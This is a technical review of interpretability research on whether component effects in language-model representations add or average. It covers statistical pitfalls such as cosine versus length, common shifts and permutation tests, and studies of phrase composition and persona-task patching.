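A cosine of 0.9 leaves at least 44% of the vector's length unexplained. The unexplained share is 19% in terms of squared length, the usual basis for "variance explained", so readers need to know which measure a study reports. The residual is larger if the prediction has the wrong length. If the prediction is $k$ times as long as the observed vector and the cosine is $c$, the relative residual norm is $\sqrt{1 + k^2 - 2kc}$.

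Fujikawa and colleagues also tested the sum rule on the displacements caused by adding components to an agent's harness (the software that manages its history and planning). They report a cosine of 0.90 and a length ratio of 0.98, where averaging would give a ratio of 0.5. For a displacement with exactly those values, the formula gives an error of 45% for the sum rule and 58% for the mean rule. These errors are fairly close because both predictions are off in direction by the same amount, so the length ratio distinguishes the two rules much more clearly.

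Telling a sum from a mean therefore requires comparing sizes, and even one composite can be enough. In *PERSONA* (2026), adding two steering vectors by hand moved a carelessness score from 2.8 to 11.2, exactly as the summed effects predict. Averaging the effects would have given 7.0. The high cosines for "simple addition" of word vectors in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* fit averaging equally well, because cosine ignores length.

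Plots can show the size of a combined shift, but they may hide other errors. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* plots its two prompt changes in the plane spanned by their average shifts. The composite would fall at the far corner of a parallelogram if the effects add, and halfway along the diagonal if they average. The plot doesn't show any part of the composite's shift outside this plane, so it needs a relative residual norm next to it.

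### A worked example

Take four components with single effects $A = 9$, $B = 4$, $C = 2$ and $D = -2$. The numbers are invented. An experimenter measures all six pairs:

| Pair | Observed | Mean rule | Its error | Sum rule | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $AB$ | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 13 | 6 |
| $AC$ | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 11 | 6 |
| $AD$ | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 3 |
| $BC$ | 3.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 6 | 2.8 |
| $BD$ | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
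| $CD$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average | 3.1 | | 0.68 | | 3.53 |

Both rules rank the first four pairs correctly and swap the last two. Two ranks are off by one each, so $\sum d_i^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 1 - 12/210 = 0.94$ for either rule. This correlation alone could be reported as strong support for either rule, so it can't show which one fits better.

The mean absolute error is 0.68 for the mean rule and 3.53 for the sum rule. For comparison, ignoring the components and guessing the observed average, 3.1, for every pair gives an error of 2.27. The sum rule therefore predicts the pairs' values worse than a constant does, even though it orders the pairs almost perfectly. About half of the mean rule's total error comes from $BD$, which would be worth measuring again.

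The slope on the summed effects is 191.2/379, or 0.50, which matches the mean rule. This calculation forces the line through the origin. With a free intercept, the same six points give a slope of 0.56 and an intercept of −0.54. Both fits are valid, so a published slope of 0.56 might reflect either the choice of line or a departure from averaging. In *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain*, brain scans of an object-selective region gave average slopes of 0.573 for the most reliable measurement points and 0.561 for all of them. These slopes differed significantly from 0.5, the value for exact averaging, but not from 0.55, the value from monkey neurons.

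The stronger-part rule does badly on the invented data, with a rank correlation of 0.83 and an error of 3.07 (counting $C$ as the stronger part of $CD$). A more sensitive check uses the gap between the two single effects, because the larger of two numbers is their mean plus half their gap:

$$\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_A + \Delta_B) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lvert\Delta_A - \Delta_B\rvert$$

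If the mean rule's misses grow with the gap, the composite is shifted towards the stronger part. Fitting the six misses to half the gap gives a coefficient of −0.04, where averaging predicts 0 and the stronger-part rule predicts 1. People's judgments can fall between these two predictions. In *Morality Judgments*, Birnbaum (1972) asked people to rate pairs of bad acts and found that the ratings depended on the range of the two acts' values as well as on their average. A model with a range term explained more than half of the variance that the additive models had left unexplained.

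### A common shift can look like averaging

A slope near one half has a less interesting explanation that the experimenter must exclude. Suppose that adding any text to a prompt shifts the hidden state by some amount $c$, perhaps because the prompt is longer or now contains a list, and that the specific effects $a$ and $b$ add on top of this:

$$\Delta_A = c + a, \qquad \Delta_B = c + b, \qquad \Delta_{AB} = c + a + b$$

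Suppose two components have single effects $c + a$ and $c + b$, where $c$ is the same for both and $a$ and $b$ depend on their content, and the pair's effect is $c + a + b$. The sum rule predicts $2c + a + b$, which is off by $c$, while the mean rule is off by half of $a + b$. With $c = 10$, $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the single effects are 12 and 11 and the pair's effect is 13. The mean rule predicts 11.5 and the sum rule predicts 23. Averaging seems to fit much better, although the parts that depend on content add exactly.

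A baseline prompt with an unusual hidden state causes the same problem. Subtracting that state puts the same error into every effect, and the error behaves just like $c$. Experimenters can guard against this by averaging over several baseline wordings, or by using one set of baselines for the single effects and another for the composites.

For effects that are single numbers, fitting a line with a free intercept helps distinguish the mean rule from addition with a common shift. Under addition with a common shift, the composites lie on a line with slope 1 and intercept $-c$, while under the mean rule the slope is one half and the intercept is zero. In the worked example, the slope stayed near one half when the intercept was free, so addition with a common shift could not explain that result.

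For vectors, the experimenter can estimate the common shift from components unrelated to the property under test and subtract it. Replacing absent components with fillers of equal length also removes the shift, but it hides averaging. If the experimenter deletes the absent components instead, a common shift can look like averaging. No single design avoids both problems, and agreement between the two is much better evidence than a precise fit in either one.

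Unrelated components also provide a better reference level than random noise. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) took a steering direction extracted for two traits together and removed the part that lies in the plane of the two single-trait directions. An exact linear combination would leave no residual. When white noise replaced the single-trait directions, the residual was about 1. Unrelated directions left well under 1, because all the directions share a component, and the correct pair left about half as much as the unrelated ones. A comparison with noise alone would therefore have attributed to the correct pair some of the fit that unrelated directions also achieve. The method chooses the best weights for each joint direction, so it doesn't test whether those weights are one half or 1.

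### Controls for position, noise and shared parts

Position can change how much a component counts. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, gave models one letter per conversational turn and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The letters' weights varied with position when the models answered directly, but letting the models think first made the weights nearly uniform. Every component should therefore appear in every position, with the prompts matched for length.

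The results for each order should then stay separate. If a model gives whichever component comes first a weight of 0.2 and the other 0.8, averaging over both orders gives each component a weight of 0.5, and the mean rule seems to hold although the model never weights the two equally. Averaging over prompts can mislead in a similar way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that a steering vector with a useful average effect often has no effect, or the opposite of the intended one, on individual samples. It is safer to compute a rule's error for each prompt and then average the errors than to average the effects first.

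Measurement noise lowers the fitted slope. If two independent measurements of the summed effects correlate at only 0.5, a line fitted to either one has on average half the true slope, so a model that adds exactly would show a slope of 0.5 instead of 1. Repeating the measurements reveals the problem. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which covers how steering towards one behaviour affects 67 behaviours, built its table of effects twice from separate sets of prompts and compared the results. It also set effects that failed a reliability test to zero. This is reasonable for listing dependable effects, but in a test of the sum rule it could remove many small effects that together are large.

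The mean and sum rules need held-out data even though they have no weights to fit, because the experimenter still chooses a layer, a direction and a baseline, and can easily choose the ones that favour a rule. The experimenter can avoid this by making those choices on some composites and reporting errors on others. Held-out data is even more important when weights are fitted. Ma and colleagues scored their fitted models on 128 further combinations per prompt, which used the same 16 features as the combinations for fitting, so this tests new combinations of familiar parts. A stricter test would hold out a component together with every composite that contains it.

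Shared components also affect significance tests. In the worked example, $A$ belongs to three of the six pairs, so those pairs are not independent. A test that shuffles the six observed values ignores this. Of the 720 possible orders, 6 match the predictions at least as well as the real data do, which gives a p-value of 0.008. The appropriate test shuffles the four single effects among the components and recalculates all six predictions. Of the 24 ways to do this, 2 reach a rank correlation of 0.94, so the p-value is 0.083, ten times as large.

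If the test statistic is the mean rule's absolute error, the true assignment has the lowest error of the 24 possible assignments, which gives a p-value of 1 in 24, or 0.042. This is the lowest p-value that a permutation test of this kind can give with four components. Measuring each pair more times would reduce the noise but would not change that limit. Adding a fifth component would lower it to 1 in 120.

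In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) formed 703 pairs from 38 models, so their pairs had the same dependence. To estimate uncertainty, they resampled whole models, each with all of its pairs, instead of resampling the pairs. A simple version of this method for the worked example is to leave out each component in turn, along with its three pairs. The mean rule's error then ranges from 0.40 to 1.00 and the sum rule's from 2.07 to 4.93, so the mean rule's advantage doesn't depend on any one component.

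Permuting components tests only whether the single effects help to predict the composites, not whether they combine by one rule. Detecting a departure from a rule requires simulated data in which the rule holds. Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets in which identity attributes had their usual effects but did not interact, each with 738 pairs of attribute values to check. The usual audit criterion, tested against fully shuffled identities, wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset. Shuffling had removed the single effects along with the interactions, so ordinary additive effects stood out by comparison.

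Their replacement measures each pair's distance from the additive prediction and uses a Freedman–Lane test, which keeps the fitted single effects and shuffles only the residuals. It wrongly flagged 0.09 pairs per dataset on average. When they planted real interactions, it found 84% of them, compared with 32% for the usual criterion with a repaired test. The method is less reliable on answers rounded to a questionnaire scale, because rounding creates interactions. With rounded answers, it produced at least one false flag in 20% of datasets. A test of the mean rule could work the same way, using the mean rule's predictions instead of the additive ones.

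### The closest published test

No published study appears to report both a rank correlation and an error for the mean rule's predictions of composite effects in a language model. Nor does any appear to compare the mean with the sum in the residual stream. The closest work is *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026), which compares eight models' estimates of survey answers with those of real respondents. The models estimated how Americans with one, two or three demographic features, such as Black Republicans, would answer questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys.

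Their main test uses a model's errors to infer which features it takes into account. A model distorts each group's answers in a characteristic way, so if it takes both features of a pair into account, the pair's error should show both distortions. They compared the direction of the pair's error with that of each single-feature error and that of their sum. For GPT-4o-mini, the closer of the two single-feature errors matched the pair's error better than the sum did in 78.4% of cases. For the other seven models, this figure ranged from 75.3% to 81.2%.

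Rennard and Xypolopoulos calibrated the comparison with artificial pairs made from GPT-4o-mini's errors and run-to-run noise, because the better of two candidates has an advantage over a single candidate. When the artificial pairs added exactly, a single feature still won 40.3% of the time. When one feature had no influence, the other won 84.3% of the time. The observed rate of 78.4% is close to that 84.3%.

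This contest compares cosines, so the mean rule loses wherever the sum rule loses. But Rennard and Xypolopoulos made no artificial pairs that average. Averaging would halve the signal without reducing the noise, so a single feature would win more than 40.3% of the time, though it's unclear how much more. The calibrated contest is therefore stronger evidence against addition than against averaging.

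Two of their other results are close to what averaging predicts, but neither can distinguish averaging from addition. The pair's error was typically 0.59 times as long as the sum of the single errors, where the mean rule predicts 0.5. When they fitted a separate weight to each single error, the weights typically totalled 0.98, which they describe as a budget of one identity, and the mean rule predicts 1. Both results use errors rather than effects measured from a baseline, and a model's errors have a large part in common. Even the error for an unrelated feature had a median cosine of 0.84 with the pair's error. Adding two errors counts the common part twice. In a simple geometry with that much overlap, exact addition of the feature-specific parts would still give a ratio of about 0.55 and weights totalling about 1.06.

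The split between the weights is more informative. The larger weight typically made up 88% of the total, whereas both equal-weight rules predict 50%. Noise may have exaggerated this imbalance, because individual fitted weights are unstable when the errors are nearly parallel. Pooling the pairs would have hidden the imbalance, since the first feature dominated in some pairs and the second in others. As a result, the median weights across all pairs were 0.45 and 0.50, almost exactly what the mean rule predicts.

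Rennard and Xypolopoulos also ran the comparison on effects, measured relative to each model's answers for an average American, which removes the shared error. For GPT-4o-mini, the sum beat the better single feature in 9.3% of cases, compared with 29.7% for a perfect adder with the same noise. For real subgroups, the sum won in 44.4% of cases, against a ceiling of 49.3%, and the fitted weights were typically 0.95 and 0.95, so the method does detect addition where it exists.

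The models' behaviour resembles the stronger-part rule, but the feature a model keeps is often not the one with the larger effect on real people's opinions. The models kept the feature with the larger effect in only 53% to 58% of cases, compared with the 50% to 52% expected by chance.

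## Is a phrase's representation close to the average of its words' representations?

Researchers have tested phrases more often than any other composite, and they usually find that a phrase's vector points in nearly the same direction as the mean of its words' vectors. This is weaker evidence for averaging than it seems, because the sum of the words' vectors points in the same direction as their mean, and in many models even unrelated phrases have similar vectors.

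### Averages of words in context

Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, ran two-word phrases through BERT and four similar models, most of them trained to fill in masked words. They represented each phrase as a single vector in several ways, including the hidden state of its last word, the state of a special token that many applications use as a summary of the input, and the average of the states of the phrase's own tokens. For 3,345 pairs of phrases, they checked whether the cosine between the two vectors tracked people's ratings of how similar the phrases were. Averages tracked these ratings best across models and layers.

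They then kept only the 410 pairs in which both phrases have the same two words in opposite orders. People rated "adult female" and "female adult" as similar (0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1), but "law school" and "school law" as much less similar (0.38). On these pairs the correlation dropped sharply in every model, often to about zero.

If a phrase's vector were the equal-weight mean or sum of the vectors its words have when they appear alone, "law school" and "school law" would have identical vectors. So would every other reversed pair, and the vectors couldn't reflect differences in the ratings. The low correlations are consistent with that prediction. But when Yu and Ettinger placed the phrases in full sentences, the correlations on reversed pairs rose, and the highest came from averaged token vectors in the last layers of XLM-RoBERTa. Those averages must therefore contain information about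 word order that is missing from an equal-weight combination of the isolated words' vectors.

Yu and Ettinger averaged the tokens after the model had processed them together, so the state for "school" may already have depended on "law". Their averages can show what a phrase's tokens jointly represent, but not whether the model's vector for a phrase is the mean of the vectors it gives the separate words.

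### Predicting a phrase from its two parts

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, examined that second question more directly. They took 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure, and split each phrase in two along its grammatical tree, so that "green eggs and ham" becomes "green eggs" and "and ham". They ran the phrase and each part separately through BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, then tried to predict the phrase's vector $r(x)$ from its parts' vectors, $r(a)$ and $r(b)$.

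| Map | Prediction of $r(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Addition | $r(a) + r(b)$ |
| One part alone | $r(a)$, or $r(b)$ |
| Linear | $\alpha_1 r(a) + \alpha_2 r(b)$ |
| Affine | $\alpha_1 r(a) + \alpha_2 r(b) + \beta$ |
| Nonlinear | The output of a small neural network |

The first two maps have no parameters to fit. Liu and Neubig trained the others on 90% of the phrases and scored every map by cosine similarity on held-out phrases. The affine map did best in most cases. It usually still did best when they varied the amount of training data, a test that penalizes maps that need many examples to do well.

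The affine map outperformed the neural network, but this doesn't rule out interaction between the parts. The dimensions Liu and Neubig give imply that their network handles one coordinate at a time, taking the two numbers at the same position in $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ and returning one, so it couldn't have captured an interaction between different coordinates.

For BERT's summary token, the fitted weights were 12 for the left part and 20 for the right. Cosine ignores length, so only the ratio of the weights matters, and their large size isn't evidence against either rule. Rescaled to total 1, they are clearly unequal, at 0.375 and 0.625. The right part tends to be longer when trees are split this way, which may explain some of its extra weight.

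Liu and Neubig also used a second kind of vector, the average over all the tokens in the input. Here a good fit is partly guaranteed. If $a$ has $n_a$ tokens, $b$ has $n_b$, and context changed nothing, then (leaving aside special tokens)

$$r(x) = \frac{n_a\,r(a) + n_b\,r(b)}{n_a + n_b}$$

This is a weighted mean that the experimenter computed. The summary token is the better test because the model itself has to combine the words there.

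### How a shared part inflates the cosine

Liu and Neubig warn that almost all of their cosines are very high because of anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to cluster in a narrow cone. To show how much this matters, in an invented example every vector contains the same shared part, of length 3, and each word adds its own part of length 1, at right angles to everything else. The table gives the cosine between the sum of the two words' vectors and each of four possible phrase vectors.

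| What the phrase's vector contains | Cosine with the summed words |
|---|---|
| Shared part and the mean of the two words' own parts | 1.000 |
| Shared part and the sum of the two words' own parts | 0.978 |
| Shared part and the first word's own part only | 0.975 |
| Shared part and something unrelated to either word | 0.923 |

A phrase can therefore have a cosine of 0.92 even when its words contributed nothing to its representation. The first two rows also show that plain addition tests the mean rule. Adding raw vectors counts the shared part twice, which the sum rule doesn't do. Because cosine ignores the length of the result, a high score for "simple addition" means that the phrase's vector points close to the direction the mean rule predicts. A phrase that follows the sum rule exactly scores slightly lower than one that follows the mean rule exactly.

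The usual remedy is to compare the score with the cosine between unrelated phrases. In the example, that cosine is 0.900. The summed words score 0.923 even in the last row, so they appear to predict the phrase better than chance when they predict nothing. Their score is higher because adding two word vectors doubles the part they share, while the parts unique to each, which are at right angles, add up to less than double. A fair baseline compares the prediction for one phrase with the actual vector of another. Liu and Neubig do this by dividing each map's error by its error on a randomly chosen phrase, and the affine map still did best in most cases.

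### Compounds and adjective–noun phrases in embedding models

*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* applied similar maps to four newer models. Three are commercial embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. The fourth is BERT, for which the paper used the summary token's vector at the last layer. The paper used two datasets. The first has 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore" and "dumbbell", with human ratings of their meanings. The second has all 625 combinations of 25 adjectives with 25 nouns, including unlikely ones such as "metal papaya".

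The study compared plain addition with weighted addition, element-by-element multiplication, a formula that stretches one vector towards the other, a neural network, and ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression predicts each coordinate of the phrase from every coordinate of both words. This takes about 1.2 million weights for Google's vectors, while plain addition takes none.

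| Model | Adjective–noun phrases: addition | Compounds: addition | Compounds: ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| BERT | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

Averaged over the three commercial models, addition reached 89% of ridge regression's cosine on compounds, which the study calls surprisingly good for such a simple model. The gap is wider when measured by squared length. With the best possible rescaling, addition leaves about 27% of the squared length of a compound's vector unexplained for Google's model, and ridge regression leaves 15%. For OpenAI's model, the figures are 63% and 41%.

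Addition probably comes close to ridge regression partly because the sum already contains the shared part and both words' own parts, so ridge regression gains less from its extra weights. The neural network did no better than ridge regression on any of the four models, which suggests that interactions between the words contribute little. But the network's last hidden layer had only 128 units, too few to produce arbitrary vectors with 768 or more coordinates, so it might have missed interactions that exist.

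BERT shows why the cosines need a reference level. It has the highest cosine for compounds under addition, yet the study ranks it as the least compositional of the four. The study measured how far the cosines for real predictions separate from the cosines between random pairs of compounds, on a scale where 0 means no separation. The commercial models scored about 0.82 under addition and BERT scored 0.29, because random pairs of compounds are also close together in BERT. (The reference here is pairs of actual compounds instead of mismatched predictions, so it has the weakness described above.)

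The study also fitted the two weights. Testing pairs such as 0.6 and 0.4 gave equal weights for OpenAI and BERT, and 0.6 for the first word for Google and Mistral. A second method allowed any weights and gave larger ones in similar ratios, such as 4.07 and 2.99 for Google. The fitted weights raised the cosine by at most 0.002 over plain addition. Equal weights, which both the mean and sum rules require, are therefore about as good as any other fixed pair for compounds.

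Fixed weights don't describe individual phrases as well. If two word vectors have equal length, their mean makes the same angle with each, so a phrase represented by that mean should be equally similar to both words. But in the adjective–noun data, some words dominated. In Mistral's vectors, phrases with "watermelon" or "beige" clustered near that word, while phrases with "tree" or "brown" were spread out. The dominant words tend to be the less common ones. This resembles the weighted averaging that Bao and Tsao found in face neurons, where the input with the stronger drive got more weight.

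None of these results can show whether a phrase's vector is as long as the mean of its words' vectors or as long as their sum. Commercial services commonly rescale every embedding to length 1, which removes this difference. These embeddings also aren't residual stream states, because training has shaped them so that the angles between them reflect similarity between texts. The state of BERT's summary token is closer to a residual stream state, but BERT normalizes after every addition, so the state's length can't simply double when a second word is added.

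### Transparent and opaque compounds

The meaning of a transparent compound, such as "bookstore", follows from its parts, while that of an opaque compound, such as "ladybird", does not. If a model represented these meanings faithfully, adding the parts' representations should predict the compound's representation much better for transparent compounds than for opaque ones.

The 2025 study found only a weak correlation between how easily people could guess a compound's meaning from its parts and how well its words' vectors predict the compound's vector. The correlation was 0.28 for Google, 0.23 for OpenAI, 0.22 for Mistral and −0.11 for BERT. Even at 0.28, people's ratings account for only about 8% of the variation in how well addition predicts a compound's vector. The study's claim that transparent phrases lie close to their summed words and opaque ones don't is stronger than these correlations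 support.

The adjective–noun phrases are all transparent, and in the three commercial models addition predicts them better than it predicts compounds, by 0.04 to 0.09. Spelling could explain some of this difference. A phrase like "red ball" is written as two words, while a compound is usually written as one, which the tokenizer may split in places that don't match its parts.

The study also made 10,000 new compounds, such as "zoodough", by joining parts of existing ones at random. These new compounds can't have acquired opaque meanings. In Mistral, the sum of the parts' vectors had an average cosine of 0.862 with the compound's vector for invented compounds and 0.854 for real ones. The gap should be larger if opaque meanings put many real compounds' vectors far from those of their parts.

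The study concludes from the invented compounds that compositionality comes from the models' architecture instead of their training. That doesn't follow, because the models had been trained, even though they had never seen these words. An untrained copy of each model would be the right comparison, but the results would need careful interpretation because an untrained network can appear to average for trivial reasons, as VGG-16 did.

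To study idioms, Liu and Neubig matched each one with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency, such as "baker's town" for "devil's advocate". Three people rated how far each phrase's meaning follows from its parts. These ratings mostly did not correlate with how well the affine map predicted the phrase's representation. In most models, the map fit names of people, places and organizations less well than other phrases, as expected. But in the summary-token vectors, it also fit simple article-noun phrases less well, even though their meaning follows directly from their parts.

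A phrase's vector can therefore be close to the average of its words' vectors whether or not the phrase's meaning is close to a mix of the words' meanings. When the meaning can't be worked out from the words, the model may store it in a part of the vector too small to change the cosine much. Or the model may compute it at another layer or token, for instance with neurons that respond to a fixed compound as a whole.

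### A word and its grammatical class

The whole space may also be the wrong place to look for additivity. Effects could add exactly along the directions that represent the components and interact elsewhere, or the other way round. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, provide some evidence on this from single words. They chose 78 word forms that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. For each word in each class, they averaged its hidden states over many sentences and split the result into four parts:

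$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha$ is the part of word $i$ that stays the same in both classes, $\beta$ is the part that class $c$ adds to every word, and $\gamma$ is the interaction, specific to that word in that class. To stop noise from inflating the interaction, they computed everything twice, once from each half of the sentences, and counted only what the two results had in common. On simulated data with no interaction, the method gave a typical interaction share of almost exactly zero.

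They applied it to three Pythia models and three trained on the kind of text available to children, with between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters. At the last layer, the shares of squared length (leaving out $\mu$) were:

| Part | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66–84% | 83–90% |
| Class | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Interaction | 10–25% | 5–9% |

The interaction was below 1% at the embedding layer, where the representations don't yet include context, so it arises in the layers that follow. Some of it could come from the surrounding words, since nouns and verbs follow different words. But a linear prediction from the preceding word's hidden state explained only 8% to 21% of the last-layer interaction, and essentially none when Houghton and colleagues mismatched the words.

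These shares make the representation look mostly additive, because the word itself accounts for so much. The sum rule makes a sharper prediction, which is that changing class shifts every word by the same vector. With two classes, the common part of that shift has the fraction

$$\frac{\text{class share}}{\text{class share} + \text{interaction share}}$$

of its squared length. That gives 25% to 41% for nouns and verbs, depending on the model, and 37% to 52% for subjects and objects. Most of what happens to "walk" when it becomes a verb is therefore particular to "walk", at least in the first comparison.

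The mean rule does no better, because it also predicts a uniform shift, only a shorter one. Even if the shifts had been uniform, the analysis could not have distinguished the two rules. Every word in a sentence has a grammatical class, so the fitted parts would absorb any constant factor, as in the regressions on personas.

Houghton and colleagues also measured how much the parts' directions overlap. The word effects are nearly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes, which contains less than 1% of their squared length. For nouns and verbs, 11% to 24% of the interaction lies in the subspace that the word and class effects span together, compared with the 2% to 6% that would lie in randomly oriented subspaces of the same size.

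Within that subspace, the interaction's share for nouns and verbs falls from 10–25% to 1–7%, so the effects are closer to additive there than in the whole space. Some improvement is inevitable, because the subspace contains all of the word and class effects by definition. Restricting the analysis to the subspace also doesn't remove the interaction, which still overlaps it several times more than expected by chance.

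The part outside the shared class direction also carries information about grammatical class. After removing that direction from every hidden state, Houghton and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses. It was right 90% of the time in the largest child-text model and 94% in the largest Pythia, against about 50% with shuffled labels. An experimenter who measured only the shared direction would miss this information.

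Small interactions can also arise when the training data has only additive structure. In a separate experiment, Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages, some of them purely additive. On the additive languages, networks with a ReLU nonlinearity produced a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected from false alarms alone. The interaction's typical share was only 0.6% in the widest networks, far below the shares in the language models.

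### Replacing a word's tokens with their mean

The studies so far compare vectors but don't test how the model uses them. *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) tests this by changing the model's internal states. Its method, Constituent-Aware Pooling, replaces the states of a word's tokens at a chosen layer with a single vector, then runs the remaining layers on the shortened sequence. The vector can be the mean of those states, their sum, the largest value at each coordinate, or the last token's state. If later layers need only the mean, replacing the states with it shouldn't change the model's answers.

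In the main task, the model read a dictionary definition and had to name the word. Aljaafari and colleagues used only items that the model had answered correctly before the intervention. The table shows the percentage of these items that it got wrong afterward.

| Model | Pooling | First layers (1%) | 25% of depth | 75% of depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Mean | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
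| | Sum | 6.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| | Max | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2B | Mean | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| | Sum | 23.8 | 19.3 | 24.7 | 10.6 |
| | Max | 97.9 | 86.3 | 52.4 | 6.9 |
| Qwen-3B | Mean | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| | Sum | 11.4 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| | Max | 12.6 | 18.6 | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama3-8B | Mean | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| | Sum | 24.9 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| | Max | 25.5 | 20.0 | 7.3 | 2.8 |

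Averaging usually reduces accuracy most in the early layers. Llama3-8B loses a quarter of its correct answers when the averaging is done in the first layers, but only 6% when it is done a quarter of the way up. By then the tokens of a word have had some chance to exchange information, and later layers can apparently work with their average. In Gemma-2B, however, averaging reduces accuracy most three quarters of the way up. The small losses at the last layer are less informative, because the answer comes from the final token and almost no attention remains that could use information from the others.

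These losses come from relatively few changes, since most words in the definitions are a single token, which pooling leaves unchanged. Pooling shortened the sequence by an average of only 3% in GPT-2 and Qwen and about 10% in Gemma and Llama, so the loss per merged word is larger than it appears from the totals.

The sum beats the mean in seven of the table's 16 comparisons, loses in six and ties in three, although Aljaafari and colleagues describe the sum as consistently the best replacement. The results are probably this close because of normalization, since the two vectors differ only in length. A control experiment supports this explanation, as rescaling the pooled vectors to the original length changed accuracy by less than 3 percentage points in five of six comparisons.

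Pooling therefore can't distinguish the two rules either, even though it measures behaviour instead of cosines. It does show that the later layers can mostly process a word from its direction alone, and that not every summary of the tokens works. Keeping only the last token's state a quarter of the way through the layers eliminated 95% of Llama3-8B's correct answers.

Merging random groups of tokens instead of the tokens of a word lowered accuracy by a further 8 to 55 percentage points, so the shorter sequence alone doesn't explain the losses. Another control kept the sequence at its original length by repeating the pooled vector in every position it replaced, and accuracy dropped to between 3% and 32%. Aljaafari and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on details spread over a word's tokens. But a single copy of the same vector had preserved 67% to 97% of the answers, so the repetition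 itself probably caused much of the drop.

Aljaafari and colleagues tested more directly how words combine by pooling whole phrases. They used an automatic parser to find the phrases, then merged each one into a single vector. Accuracy fell sharply on tasks that asked for a synonym or a more general term, where the prompt is only a few words long. They conclude that the models don't reliably organize text into the kinds of phrases linguists describe. A phrase's average can also fail simply because it discards word order, as Yu and Ettinger's reversed pairs suggest.

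## How do personas, tasks and examples combine within one prompt?

The parts of a prompt can be related in several ways, whereas the words of a phrase all contribute to one meaning. A persona and a task should both apply in full. Worked examples of one task mostly repeat the same information, while examples of two different tasks give the model alternatives. In a two-step task, the second step needs the result of the first. A rule for combining effects that works for one of these relations may not work for the others.

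### Replacing a hidden state with the sum rule's prediction

Xu's study of role prompts, with its four prompts for each persona-task pair, is the most direct test of addition. After measuring the effects, Xu used activation patching. While the model processed the full prompt, Xu replaced the hidden state at one layer and position with the state that the sum rule predicts:

$$\hat h_{XY} = h_{BB} + \Delta_X + \Delta_Y = h_{XB} + h_{BY} - h_{BB}$$

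The remaining layers then ran as usual. Xu fed the patched model the ten tokens that the unpatched model had written and measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. If the sum rule's state works as well as the real one, the divergence is near zero.

The first set of prompts paired four personas (Warren Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou) with three tasks, such as writing a haiku about Monday mornings. The table gives the median KL divergence for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers.

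| Position | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 0.371 | 1.371 |
| First generated token | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.049 | – |
| Second generated token | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.060 | – |

The pattern was flatter in two Qwen models, where the value at the last prompt token rose from about 0.02 or 0.03 in early layers to about 0.07 in later ones. In a larger set of 48 pairs, with each persona described in a full sentence, Gemma's median at layer 14 was 0.229. Xu concludes that persona and task combine additively in the early and middle layers, near the start of the answer.

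The vectors themselves match less closely. At layer 14, the median cosine between the joint effect and the summed effects was 0.874 at the last prompt token, so the interaction term is at least 49% as long as the joint effect. In the 48-pair set, the cosine was 0.818, which makes the interaction term at least 58% as long. Xu acknowledges that the interaction is large and suggests that the normalization step in the next layer may absorb part of it.

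These cosines don't even show that both parts matter. In the 48-pair set, the persona and task shifts were nearly at right angles to each other, with a median cosine of 0.171. If the model ignored the persona completely, the joint effect would be just the task's shift. Its cosine with the sum of the two shifts would still be 0.77 if they had equal lengths. If the task's shift were twice as long as the persona's, the cosine would be 0.91, which is higher than the observed value.

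The mean rule has the same cosines as the sum rule, so only the patching could separate them. An experimenter would have to patch in the mean rule's state as well, which is simply halfway between $h_{XB}$ and $h_{BY}$. Xu patched in only the sum. (The fillers in the empty slots also favour the sum rule, as the earlier calculation for one attention head showed.)

### Does a low KL divergence show that effects add?

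A low divergence might mean that the predicted state is right, or that the state at that site matters so little that a wrong one barely changes the predictions. The second explanation is quite plausible at layer 6, because the persona and task are still in the prompt and twenty later layers can use them again through attention. In addition, only the first of the ten predictions comes directly from the patched position. The other nine come from later tokens, which can also attend to the persona's text.

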